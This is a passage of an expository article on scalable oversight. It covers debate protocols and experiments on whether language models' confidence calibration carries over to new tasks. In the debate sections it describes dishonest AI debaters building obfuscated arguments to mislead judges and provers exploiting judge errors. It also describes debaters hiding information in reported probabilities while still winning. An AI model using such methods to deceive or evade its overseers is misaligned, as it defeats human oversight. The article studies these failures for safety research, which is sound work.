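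This is the *obfuscated arguments problem*, which Barnes and Christiano described in *Debate update* (2020) after running debates between people on physics questions. They found that a dishonest debater could build such an argument for every question they studied.

Their recipe also works in formal logic. Someone defending a false statement F can choose a statement A that is about 50% likely to be true, and claim both "A" and "A implies F". If A is true, only "A implies F" is false; otherwise, only "A" is false. They can split each claim again in a similar way, and after ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, only one of which is false. A judge who examines one at random will approve it 1,023 times out of 1,024.

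An honest argument can look much the same, because it too may have a thousand steps that all need to be right, and a dishonest opponent can say that one of them is probably wrong without knowing which. Barnes and Christiano concede that a judge might notice which argument is suspicious in the prime-number example, but they found no such sign in the physics debates. They concluded that debate may verify only arguments that are small enough to search at random or robust enough to survive a few errors.

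### Prover-estimator debate, round by round

The honest debater in these examples does know something useful, namely that each of the 1,024 claims has about one chance in 1,024 of being false. Prover-estimator debate lets her say so. One AI system, the *prover*, makes and splits claims. The other, the *estimator*, gives probabilities and never has to locate an error. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' version of July 2026 corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint, and works as follows:

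1. The prover states whether the main claim is true, and the estimator gives it a probability. The protocol draws a random "true" or "false" with that probability, and the prover earns a small reward if the draw matches its answer.
2. The prover declares the estimator's probability too low, too high or about right, and splits the claim into q subclaims.
3. The estimator gives a probability to every combination of true and false subclaims.
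4. The protocol draws one combination and applies an agreed rule, such as a majority vote, to see whether the claim would follow. The prover earns the difference between this result and the estimator's earlier probability if it named the right direction, and loses the difference if it named the wrong one.
5. The prover picks one subclaim. The estimator's probability for it carries over, and the process repeats from step 2.
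6. In the last round, a person judges the remaining claim, and this judgement takes the place of the random draw.

The estimator loses whatever the prover gains after step 1, and the first reward also counts against the estimator. The stakes grow by a factor of ρ each round, so the final human judgement matters most.

Suppose the laboratory's claim about the coating depends on a majority vote among twelve weathering studies, eight of which support it. With one round of splitting and ρ = 4, the weights are 1/16 for the first reward, 1/4 for the vote and 1 for the human judgement. An honest prover answers "true" and says that any probability below 100% is too low. Its average reward depends on the estimator's strategy.

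| Estimator's probability for the claim | For each supporting study | First reward | Vote | Human judgement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0.0625 | 0 | 0 | 0.0625 |
| 20% | 100% | 0.0125 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2125 |
| 20% | 80% | 0.0125 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2125 |

In the second row, the estimator denies the claim but accepts the evidence, so it is penalized for inconsistency. In the third, it stays consistent by giving an 80% chance that two of the eight supporting studies, chosen at random, are unsound. That would leave six supporting studies out of twelve, which is not a majority. But this answer implies that each study has only an 80% chance of being sound, so the estimator is penalized when a person reads one and finds that it is sound. The penalty is the same for both lies and larger than the penalty for telling the truth.

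### Stable and unstable arguments

The last row works because the estimator can deny the conclusion only by making large errors about individual studies. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument *ρ-stable* if, whenever each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being judged wrongly, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of coming out wrong. This must hold however the errors are correlated. The earlier preprint put the limit on each subclaim's probability conditional on other subclaims, while the corrected definition uses its overall probability.

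Their example is a drug that two thirds of studies find effective. To overturn the majority, one sixth of all studies, or a quarter of the favourable ones, must be wrong. A liar who spreads the errors evenly therefore needs an error of 1/4 in each favourable study to flip the result with certainty, so ρ = 4. The coating's twelve studies have the same proportions, so ρ is also 4.

A mathematical proof is much less stable. If the assistant defends its 40-page proof by claiming that each page is correct, one bad page invalidates the proof, so ρ is 40. An estimator can give the proof 20% by saying that there is an 80% chance of an error on one random page. Each page then gets 98%, and an honest prover earns 0.0125 + 0.02 = 0.0325 at the weights above. It would earn 0.0625 from an honest estimator, so the estimator does better by lying.

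Raising ρ to 40 would restore the incentive but reduce the honest prover's guaranteed reward to 1/1,600. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest sending mathematical subclaims to a proof checker such as Lean and debating only the rest.

Barnes, commenting on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), an earlier account of the protocol, pointed out that the stability condition excludes any argument in which errors can accumulate. In her view, the protocol rejects both the long honest arguments and the long dishonest ones in the examples from her original post, rather than solving the problem of telling them apart. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) accepts this limitation because a missing answer is safer than a false one, but notes that the protocol would be of little use if most relevant questions lacked stable arguments.

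### Probabilities that the prover cannot beat

A dishonest prover can split a false claim into q subclaims, one of which is false, without either side being able to tell which. The estimator then gives each subclaim a 1/q chance of being false, or 8.3% when q = 12. If the prover picks a subclaim and says the estimator's probability that it is true is too low, the prover gains 1/12 in eleven cases out of twelve and loses 11/12 in the other, for an average of zero. After another such split, the estimator's error on a typical subclaim is 1/144.

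This works only if the estimator assigns probabilities to combinations of subclaims. If it treated the twelve subclaims as independent, its probabilities would imply a 35% chance that all of them are true, even though it has correctly classified the main claim as false. The prover could then exploit the inconsistency.

The estimator's probabilities can be far from the truth for individual subclaims, as long as no test that the prover can carry out distinguishes the probabilities from the truth. This condition is outcome indistinguishability again, with the prover supplying the tests. It must hold on the subclaims that come up in debates, including those that nobody can check.

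The main theorem has two halves. Let d be the number of rounds of splitting.

- *Completeness*: if the prover can answer every subclaim correctly and its argument is ρ-stable, it has an honest strategy that earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average against any estimator. If each condition fails on at most a fraction γ of questions, this holds on at least 1 − 2γ of them.
- *Soundness*: for every prover, there is an estimator that holds the prover's average reward to at most s/ρ^(d+1) + η, where s is the share of questions the prover answers correctly and η is a chosen tolerance.

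A prover that is often wrong therefore earns less than an honest one could. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that the prover answers more than a 1 − 5ε fraction of questions correctly if it commits to a strategy, the estimator responds as well as it can, and neither can gain much by changing strategy.

The theorem's conditions are demanding. With ρ = 4, three rounds of splitting and ε = 0.01, it guarantees that more than 95% of answers are correct, but only if stability and the prover's knowledge each fail on at most one question in 25,600. Like calibration, the guarantee holds only on average over questions.

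### An estimator that exists but that nobody knows how to find

The soundness half is the claim that a good estimator exists, and the proof in the appendix gives an algorithm that would construct one. The algorithm works like the correction procedure for multicalibration. It starts with equal probabilities for every combination of subclaims and corrects them whenever a test can distinguish them from the true answers.

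Each correction therefore needs the true answers to the subclaims, which even the AI systems may be unable to find. Brown-Cohen and colleagues state that the algorithm "cannot be run", because computing the true answers would take exponential time. They use it only to show that the finished estimator is not too large. The proof therefore does not show how to train an estimator without labels for the subclaims.

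The debate does provide a training signal without those labels, because the rewards depend only on the estimator's own probabilities and the final human judgement. The proof shows that the estimator exists, but no theorem shows that ordinary training on these rewards would find it. AISI suspects that the exponential-time algorithm is necessary in general and has asked researchers either to prove this or to find natural assumptions that would allow a faster one. In a small trial with models of up to 8 billion parameters, Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, saw no reliable improvement in the estimator's calibration even when they trained it on labels for the subclaims.

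"Not too large" is also relative. The bound on the estimator's size is of order

q · 2^(3q) · n · d²/η²,

where n is the length of the question and each unit may involve a call to the prover. The exponential factor arises because q subclaims have 2^q combinations of answers, and every additional subclaim multiplies it by eight. For twelve subclaims, with the other numbers as above, the bound is about 5 × 10²¹ times the length of the question, ignoring constants, although the whole argument has only 1,728 smallest claims. The theorem is useful for long arguments that split into very few parts at a time.

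The estimator must also have access to the prover's knowledge. In the discussion of the 2025 account, Irving said that the theory treats the two systems as having the same abilities, as copies of one model would. If the prover were a stronger or very different model, it might find advantageous subclaims that the estimator could not defend against.

### Sampling instead of estimating

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer protocol without the estimator. The first debater splits its claim into subclaims and states which are true. The second debater can either show that the argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case the first debater loses, or choose a subclaim at random for the next round.

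Suppose the first debater says that eight of the twelve weathering studies support the coating, but no majority does. Then at least two of the eight statements are false, and a random pick finds a false one with probability at least 1/4, which is 1/ρ. For other ways of combining subclaims, a linear program gives the best probabilities for the random choice. The second debater can compute them from the argument's structure, without knowing which subclaims are true.

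Over three rounds, the chance of following a lie all the way to a claim a person can judge is at least 1/4³, or one in 64, so about 290 debates are enough to expose a false claim with 99% probability. This guarantee holds for each question separately rather than on average, whatever the dishonest side does. The protocol handles the same class of stable arguments as prover-estimator debate.

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it uses human judgement only by asking questions and receiving answers. Any such protocol needs on the order of ρ^d judgements for an argument with stability ρ at each of d levels. A proof that splits into 40 pages of 40 lines each would need about 1,600 judgements, as many as it has lines. Better protocols would therefore have to exploit some structure in how people judge.

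This result weakens the link between debate and calibration. If random sampling can catch errors, the overseer does not need calibrated probabilities for subclaims that nobody can check, but she still needs people to judge the final claims correctly. If a judge wrongly rejects 1% of true claims and the laboratory discards an answer after one rejection, a true answer has about a 5% chance of surviving 290 debates.

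### When the judge makes mistakes

Debaters in training have to learn from verdicts what a judge will accept. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, study how many wrong answers debaters give while learning. Questions arrive one at a time. The debaters propose an answer, argue about it and receive the judge's verdict, but they never see the true answer. When every verdict follows the correct rule, the best deterministic strategy makes at most d mistakes, where d now measures how hard the set of possible judging rules is to learn.

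For every d, there are sets of rules for which k wrong verdicts force every learner to make on the order of kd mistakes. Lechner and colleagues also give a randomised strategy that makes at most 16kd mistakes on average, which matches the lower bound up to a constant factor. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees labels and k of them are wrong, the number of mistakes is at most about k + √(kL) + L, where L measures the problem's difficulty.

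With 10,000 questions, a difficulty of 10 in both settings and 100 wrong verdicts or labels, the ordinary learner makes about 140 mistakes and the debaters make about 1,000, ignoring constants. A judge who is wrong 1% of the time could therefore produce debaters who are wrong about 10% of the time.

One of the paper's examples shows how this can happen. The debaters only have to learn whether the answer is always yes or always no. Each question has four possible debates, three of which lead to the right verdict. If the judge makes no errors, cooperating debaters can keep their expected number of mistakes below nine. But if the judge gives the wrong verdict on a random third of the first 3k questions, whatever the debaters argue, then debaters who choose debates at random get the right verdict at best 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2 of the time, so they learn nothing from the verdicts. They will be wrong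 on about half of these 3k questions, which is about 1.5k mistakes for k faulty verdicts.

These are worst cases, and a judge's errors may do less harm in practice. But a prover that is rewarded when the judge errs has an incentive to find those errors, so the overseer cannot assume they are random.

### Advisers who try to agree

Opposing debaters can also learn poorly. In another of Lechner and colleagues' examples, two opponents who each play a best strategy for their own side can be wrong on half of all questions, while debaters who cooperate to learn the rule are wrong at most once.

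In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) develop a cooperative protocol in which two AI advisers start with different answers, look for the exact point on which they disagree, and may adopt each other's view. If the advisers agree, a weak judge usually accepts their answer; otherwise, the judge only has to settle the remaining disagreement. On three expert-level benchmarks, judges were right 62.1% of the time with this protocol and 49.2% with standard debate.

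Jiang and colleagues prove that cooperation beats debate when the judge is weak enough, but the proof assumes that one adviser starts with the right answer and that both are reasonably calibrated. If calibration is measured by the Brier score, a low average score limits how often an adviser can be wrong. An adviser who picks the wrong one of two answers must have given the right one a probability of at most 50%, so it scores at least 0.25 on that question. Its error rate is therefore at most four times its average Brier score, and an average of 0.05 guarantees at most 20% wrong choices.

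To apply this result to uncheckable questions, the laboratory would have to assume that the advisers stay calibrated on those questions. Jiang and colleagues also assume that the advisers argue in good faith. If both advisers settle on the wrong answer, their agreement makes the judge more likely to accept it.

### Evidence that fails together

Even perfect judgements of subclaims have to be combined correctly. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider ten research papers by an AI system, each giving evidence that the system's successor is safe. If all ten depend on one theory of how such systems behave, anyone who treats them as independent will be far too confident in the conclusion.

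The same could happen with ten reports on the coating. Suppose the laboratory starts at even odds and each report, taken alone, doubles the odds that the coating will last. If the reports are independent, the odds rise to 1,024 to 1, a probability of 99.9%. If all ten repeat the result of one accelerated test, the odds are only 2 to 1, or 67%. Every report may describe its data correctly, so checking the reports one by one would not reveal the problem.

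Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing protocols cannot handle this well, because most combine subclaims by simple deduction. Their criticism applies only partly to prover-estimator debate. Its estimator assigns probabilities to combinations of subclaims, so it can represent studies that are sound or unsound together, and ρ-stability covers every pattern of correlation. If each of the eight favourable weathering studies has a 10% chance of being unsound, the chance of losing the majority is 19% when they fail independently and 10% when they all fail together. The worst pattern gives 40%, which is the limit that ρ = 4 sets.

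However, the protocol takes the rule for combining subclaims as given. If all twelve studies used a lamp that does not reproduce sunlight, a majority could be sound laboratory work and the coating could still fail. Someone has to decide whether a majority of such studies is good evidence of how the coating will perform over ten years outdoors. Bowkis and colleagues expect such judgements to remain difficult after any decomposition, because people have to judge the relevance of evidence as well as its accuracy.

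Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), using the older definition of stability, described how enough independent evidence can also make an argument stable through majority voting. They left open whether a person shown three pieces of evidence can tell if they are independent. AISI lists this among its research problems and asks whether debate could settle it. It also warns that human judges' biases are correlated, so asking more judges may not help.

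### Honest answers without correct ones

AISI also asks whether protocols could aim for honesty instead of correctness. The protocols in the present theorems reward a prover for correct answers that it can defend with stable arguments. If no such argument exists, the overseer may learn from a low reward that the debate has failed, but she does not learn the system's best guess. For the choice among three battery projects, an honest "60%, and I cannot do better" might be the most useful answer available.

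Under AISI's tentative definition, an answer is honest if no small computation that draws on the model's own abilities can distinguish correct runs from incorrect ones much better than chance. The model would then be using what it knows, even if it knows too little to be right. AISI hopes this weaker goal would need less stability and less computing power, but nobody has yet proved a theorem of this kind.

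A debater that is honest about each claim would still have some choice over which true things to say. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that many different true arguments can support the same correct verdict. In their model of an earlier debate protocol, a debater can slightly alter the probabilities it reports to convey information about an unrelated question and still win. The amount of information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Similarly, a debater defending the coating could choose true examples that make one battery project look attractive.

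### What takes the place of overlap and unchanged success rates

The head of the laboratory can use debate on weathering questions even if she has never checked an answer to one. She needs a stable argument for every true answer of interest, ending in claims people can judge, and a prover that can defend that answer. These conditions replace the need for overlap between checked and unchecked questions. Barnes and Christiano doubt that they hold for many important decisions. An expert may be rightly confident because of long experience with similar cases, but unable to turn that experience into steps a layperson can verify. The conditions also fail for the diamond in the vault if the tampering is too complicated for any person to understand.

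She also no longer has to assume that the assistant is as reliable on unchecked questions as on checked ones. Instead, human judgement must stay reliable on the claims that debates reach. She can test her judges on claims with known answers, but the debaters influence which claims the judges see. If judges are right on 99% of ordinary claims and 80% of those that a skilled prover steers towards, the test result will mislead her in the same way as the 70% success rate for long answers. She can look for this by having specialists re-examine a random sample of the final claims from real debates, which is far less work than checking the original answers. She would still miss any errors that the specialists share with the judges.

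## Experiments on whether language models' confidence survives a change of task

Researchers can test whether calibration carries over by training a model to give accurate confidence on one kind of task and measuring its calibration on another. They need the right answers to both, so the second task is only a stand-in for an uncheckable one. If calibration often fails to carry over between checkable tasks, overseers have little reason to trust the model's confidence on questions that nobody can check. Even if it usually does carry over, those questions may differ from the test questions in whatever makes them hard to check.

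*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) summarises two common ways of getting a confidence figure from a language model, both dating back to 2022. Kadavath and colleagues asked a model whether its own answer was true and used the probability it gave to the word "true". Lin, Hilton and Evans fine-tuned GPT-3 to state its confidence, using its measured accuracy as the target.

### A reward for accurate confidence

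Developers use reinforcement learning to train *reasoning models*, which write out their reasoning before answering. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-founded answer, and admitting ignorance gets no more than a mistake does, so the reward encourages confident guessing.

Damani and colleagues have the model state a confidence q as well, and subtract its Brier score from the reward. A right answer then earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q². If the answer has a chance p of being right, the expected reward is highest at q = p, where it equals

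p − p(1 − p)² − (1 − p)p² = p².

The average reward, p², rises with p, so the best strategy is to choose the answer most likely to be right and state its true chance of being right. An answer with an 80% chance earns 0.64 on average, and one with a 50% chance earns 0.25.

The reward for correct answers is essential. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on the Brier score alone, it learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence. Its accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE) were both zero on the training task and on six others, so its calibration carried over perfectly but was useless.

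Replacing the Brier score with a logarithmic penalty creates a similar incentive. A model then earns more by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence than by making an honest attempt, unless the attempt has at least a 65% chance of being right. In a simple prediction game, a model trained with this reward stopped giving valid answers entirely, but this did not happen on a realistic question-answering task.

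### Seven benchmarks, one of them familiar

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about seven billion parameters, on 20,000 questions adapted from the HotpotQA benchmark. HotpotQA questions require facts from more than one paragraph, and the researchers removed some of the relevant paragraphs from many of the training questions so that the model would often have reason to be unsure. They then tested it on ordinary HotpotQA questions and six other benchmarks.

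| Benchmark | Accuracy with calibration reward | ECE with calibration reward | ECE with ordinary reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (training task) | 62% | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 61% | 0.06 | 0.38 |
| GPQA (expert-level science) | 42% | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 45% | 0.19 | 0.61 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 86% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 91% | 0.30 | 0.09 |
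| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 12% | 0.34 | 0.88 |

On the six unfamiliar benchmarks, the calibration reward lowered the average expected calibration error (ECE) to 0.21, from 0.40 for the original model, while the ordinary reward raised it to 0.46. Even with the calibration reward, the error was seven times as large as on HotpotQA.

The errors also went in opposite directions. Only 12% of SimpleQA answers were right, so underconfidence can explain at most 0.12 of the error there, and the rest must be overconfidence. On CommonsenseQA, 91% were right, so most of the error must be underconfidence. Lowering every confidence figure would therefore reduce the error on SimpleQA but increase it on CommonsenseQA.

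A model that stated 62% confidence for every answer, matching the accuracy on HotpotQA, would have had an average ECE of about 0.24 on the other six benchmarks. The trained model did only slightly better by this measure. Its confidence apparently did not adjust enough to the difficulty of each new benchmark.

The last column shows how testing on too few tasks can mislead an overseer. The model trained with the ordinary reward stated 85% to 100% confidence in nearly every answer. It was right about 90% of the time on CommonsenseQA, so it looked better calibrated there than the model trained for calibration. On SimpleQA, the same high confidence led to an error of 0.88.

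Adding up a model's confidence in competing answers can sometimes reveal overconfidence, even when nobody knows the right answer. Damani and colleagues put the same question to the model many times and added up its average confidence in each answer. Where only one answer can be right, the total should not exceed 100%. It stayed close to 100% on HotpotQA but exceeded it on unfamiliar tasks. The head of the laboratory could use this check on her coating. If the assistant sometimes says "it will last" with 70% confidence and sometimes "it will fail" with 60%, at least one figure is too high. A total of 100% is much weaker evidence that the figures are right, because 90% and 10% add up to 100% even if the correct figures are 10% and 90%.

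Wang, Ma and Liu (2025), in *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt*, build this constraint into the prompt by asking the model to list all possible answers, including "none of the above" for open-ended questions, with probabilities that add up to 100%. This reduced the ECE of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 without further training, from 0.28 to 0.10 on open-ended tasks and from 0.26 to 0.14 on multiple-choice tasks.

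### A good score on the training task says little about the next task

Damani and colleagues also left the answering model unchanged and trained three separate predictors to judge whether its answers were right. They trained all three on HotpotQA answers.

| Source of the confidence figure | ECE on HotpotQA | Average ECE on six other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained with the calibration reward | 0.03 | 0.21 |
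| Separate classifier, logarithmic loss | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| Separate classifier, squared loss | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| Linear probe of the model's internal state | 0.10 | 0.38 |

All four score well on HotpotQA. An overseer who saw only those scores could not have predicted that the errors on other tasks would be so large, or that they would differ by 17 percentage points.

The order in this table at least stays the same, but the order changed in a larger comparison by Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*. They trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with five methods that reward accurate confidence, including Damani and colleagues' RLCR. They tested the trained models on eight mathematics benchmarks and eight others covering trivia, reading comprehension and general reasoning. The last two columns show the same methods after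 an additional training stage.

| Method | ECE, mathematics | ECE, other tasks | Mathematics, with extra stage | Other tasks, with extra stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| RLCR | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| ReDoubt | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| CoCA | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| DCPO | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| C3RL | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

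Without the extra stage, DCPO had the lowest calibration error on mathematics and the second highest on other tasks. Someone who chose a method by its calibration on checked mathematics questions would have picked one of the worst calibrated on the other tasks.

Wang and colleagues trace part of the problem to the confidence figures that models state before this training begins. In the three models they examined, fewer than 5% of responses had a confidence below 50%, and wrong answers clustered at high values much as right ones did. Reinforcement learning can learn only from figures that the model produces. The gradient for each figure, which determines how training adjusts the model, is proportional to how often the model states that figure. If a model states 95% in 99 of 100 samples, the total gradient is at most 0.02 times the largest difference in reward between two figures, even if 95%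 is badly wrong.

The RLCR model therefore kept giving a few high confidence values. On MinervaMath its accuracy was 39.1% lower than on the easier MATH-500, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

The extra stage teaches the model to use the whole scale before the reinforcement learning starts. Wang and colleagues sample 50 answers to each training question and give each answer a target halfway between the question's success rate and the answer's own score (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 30 of the 50 are right, the right answers get a target of 0.8 and the wrong ones 0.3, so the average target across all 50 answers equals the success rate of 0.6. The model then trains on equal numbers of examples at each target.

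Afterwards, all five methods had an ECE between 0.17 and 0.19 on the other tasks, so some of the failure to carry over came from a fixable fault in training. But an error of 17 points is still too large for someone who plans to accept every answer given with confidence above 90%. The models in these training experiments are small by current standards, and larger ones may behave differently.

### Calibration that nobody trained for

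A *base model* is a language model trained only to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in existing text. Base models are well calibrated on many questions without being rewarded for it. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*.

To measure confidence, the researchers have the model answer each question 50 times and group answers that mean the same, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". The model's confidence is the share of answers in the largest group, so if 35 of the 50 mean Paris, its confidence is 70%. A model is *semantically calibrated* if its confidence matches how often its most common answer is right. For example, among all questions with 70% confidence, that answer should be right 70% of the time.

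Suppose a model gives its top answer a 70% probability on certain questions but is right on only 60% of them. Lowering that probability to 60% would reduce its average logarithmic loss on those questions from 0.696 to 0.673. Training is meant to reduce this loss, so it should correct errors that are this easy to fix. Błasiok and colleagues used the same reasoning to show that large networks can become multicalibrated through ordinary training.

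Because a language model writes one token at a time, it can make every phrasing of "Paris" less likely only by adjusting its probabilities from the first token onwards. To do that, it must already be able to estimate which answer it will give. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore expect a base model to be well calibrated where it can predict the distribution of its own answers from the question alone. They prove that a model is calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would reduce its loss. They rely on weaker theorems and experiments for the rest of the argument, which is that training finds every easy improvement and that these improvements are easy when the model can predict its answers.

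The results of more than 650 experiments on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters largely fit the prediction. Base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated on two sets of math problems and two sets of factual questions, and small models were about as well calibrated as large ones. Two changes often destroyed this calibration.

The first was later training with rewards or preferences. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B. The base version and one fine-tuned to imitate example answers were better calibrated than one also trained with *direct preference optimisation*, which trains a model to give answers that raters prefer. Imitation uses the same kind of loss as the original training, so the argument still applies to it, but preference training uses a different loss.

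The second change was reasoning before answering. On school mathematics, base models that reasoned first were underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right, but it made up well under 100% of the samples. Reasoning both improved the answers and spoiled the calibration, because it let the model reach answers to hard problems that it usually could not have predicted before working through the steps. Most assistants that an overseer would use today have gone through both changes.

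Part of this theory can be tested on questions without known answers. Nakkiran and colleagues trained a small add-on to predict, from the question alone, which answers the model would give. The model was better calibrated when the add-on predicted its answers more accurately. The laboratory could run this test on its weathering questions, because the test only compares the add-on's predictions with the model's own answers.

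But the theory covers questions like those in the training data, and the loss measures agreement with its answers. If most writers are wrong about how coatings age, a model minimises its loss by repeating their mistake with high confidence. It would then be calibrated to what people write, like the human simulator that Christiano and colleagues describe, and the add-on would not reveal the problem.

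### The same answer from a different speaker

A much smaller change than a new task can also shift a model's confidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested six open models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. The average ECE was 0.06 for the base versions and 0.22 for the versions trained to follow instructions and used in a chat format, in line with Nakkiran and colleagues' findings.

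They then showed each instruction-trained model a question with a proposed answer, presented either as the model's own earlier reply or as part of the user's message, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. Models were more confident in answers presented as their own. The gap averaged 16 percentage points when the researchers read confidence from the probability of the word "true", 18 when the model stated a percentage, and 27 when it chose a phrase such as "very high".

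The question, the answer and the truth were the same in both cases, so at least one of the two confidence figures had to be wrong. Calibration was nearly always better when the answer appeared to come from the user. The laboratory's calibration test therefore covers only the format in which staff ran it. If they test the model by pasting its answers into a new conversation, but later use the original conversation to ask how confident it is, the later figures will probably be too high.

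### Correcting confidence group by group

Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024), in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, apply multicalibration, which calibrates scores within groups as well as overall, to language models' confidence scores. Questions to a language model lack the natural groups, such as age or income, found in medical or financial records.

Detommaso and colleagues group questions in two ways. They convert each question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and cluster similar questions. They also have the model answer yes-or-no questions about each one, such as whether it is about mathematics. They then run the correction algorithm for multicalibration on a set of labelled answers.

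This can easily overfit. With 1,000 checked answers, ten non-overlapping groups and 20 confidence levels, each combination of group and level contains five answers on average, so the corrections would mostly fit noise. Detommaso and colleagues therefore also correct larger sets, such as all answers in a group at or below a certain confidence. They report substantial gains in calibration and accuracy over existing methods on several question-answering datasets.

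Neither method needs the answers, so the overseer can sort her unchecked questions into the same groups and see which groups contain no checked answers with which to fit the correction.

In *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, Hansen, Devic and colleagues tested how much the additional correction helps on tabular, image and text data. It could help models that were initially poorly calibrated. Models that were already calibrated overall also tended to be fairly well calibrated within groups, and ordinary recalibration was sometimes enough. Reward training often damages calibration, so reasoning models seem good candidates for the additional correction. But the largest language models in the study had 90 million parameters, about one eightieth as many as Qwen2.5-7B.

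The most useful test for an overseer would be to fit the correction on all but one type of task and then measure calibration on the type left out. Damani and colleagues came close to this test with separate classifiers, trained on labelled HotpotQA answers to predict which answers to trust. The best classifier had an error of 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.24 elsewhere. The classifiers were not multicalibrated, but a correction by groups would have the same problem if all its labels came from HotpotQA.

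Tasks can also differ in length. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) measured the confidence of AI agents, which use tools and act over many steps, on tasks of up to 50 steps. Averaging over all stages of a task hid overconfidence that appeared only in the later ones. Treating late steps as a separate group would reveal this overconfidence, provided the laboratory has checked enough long tasks. The agents' stated confidence also did not consistently outperform a baseline that used only the step number.

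Calibration on single steps also doesn't establish how likely an agent is to complete the whole task. If an agent is right 95% of the time on each of ten steps, it gets all ten right about 60% of the time when errors are independent and 95% of the time when they always occur together. Lin and colleagues found that errors within a task were linked, so an overseer cannot calculate the chance of overall success by multiplying the probabilities for each step.

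### Telling right answers from wrong ones

For some purposes, the overseer needs only a ranking of answers by confidence. If specialists have time to examine 50 answers, for example, the overseer can send them the 50 with the lowest confidence. The usual measure of ranking quality is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A random ranking scores 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking scores 1.

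A model's confidence can still rank correct answers above incorrect ones on new tasks even when it is no longer well calibrated. For the model that Damani and colleagues trained on HotpotQA, the AUROC was 0.69 on that benchmark and averaged 0.68 on the six others, while the ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.21. This ranking ability is also why the model's confidence was more useful than a constant 62%, which would have an AUROC of 0.5.

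Conversely, a model's confidence percentages can become more accurate on average while becoming less useful for telling correct answers from incorrect ones. Wang and colleagues' extra training stage, used alone, almost halved the ECE on tasks outside mathematics, from 0.47 to 0.25, but it also reduced the AUROC on those tasks from 0.66 to 0.61.

*When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) compared two ways of ranking a model's answers by confidence. The first was self-verification, where the model judges whether its own answer is true. The second used the probability of the answer's text, adjusted for length. Both were tested on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, and TruthfulQA, which targets popular misconceptions.

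For Qwen2.5-7B, self-verification raised the AUROC from 0.56 to 0.89 on the science questions but only from 0.59 to 0.67 on the misconception questions. On the misconception questions, it lowered the AUROC from 0.61 to 0.49 for an 8B DeepSeek reasoning model and from 0.56 to 0.36 for the small model TinyLlama. This means TinyLlama was usually more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones. For another small model, rewording the verification prompt raised the AUROC from 0.55 to 0.62.

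Misconceptions matter here because many people would also accept the wrong answer. In *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models*, Abbasli, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similar contrast after splitting responses into single claims and scoring each one. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, their method had an expected calibration error of 0.006 on trivia and 0.412 on TruthfulQA, which tests misconceptions. The comparison is not a clean test of transfer, because the method used agreement between repeated answers for the trivia and the model's stated confidence for TruthfulQA. Having a second model cross-examine the first reduced the error on TruthfulQA to 0.112.

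### Declining to answer

A model can also use its confidence to decide when to withhold an answer. One way to score this is to withhold answers one at a time, starting with the least confident, and average the error rates of the remaining answers across all steps. In the trivia tests of Abbasli and colleagues, rescaling Llama-3.1-8B's confidence gave an ECE of only 0.013 and an average error rate of 0.523. Another method had a higher ECE, 0.242, but a lower average error rate, 0.400. Rescaling cannot improve this score because it changes the confidence values but not their order.

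Training a model to abstain does not give it accurate confidence either. Damani and colleagues trained a model with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.5 for "I don't know". The best strategy is to answer whenever the chance of being right is above 50%, so the model doesn't need to distinguish a 55% chance from a 95% chance. When they told this model to answer everything and state its confidence, its expected calibration error was 0.31 on HotpotQA and 0.35 on the other benchmarks, compared with 0.03 and 0.21 for the model trained with the calibration reward.

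The threshold also has to suit the user. A model trained to decline when its confidence is below 50% will answer too often for a laboratory that wants to check every answer with confidence below 90%.

### What readers do with expressions of doubt

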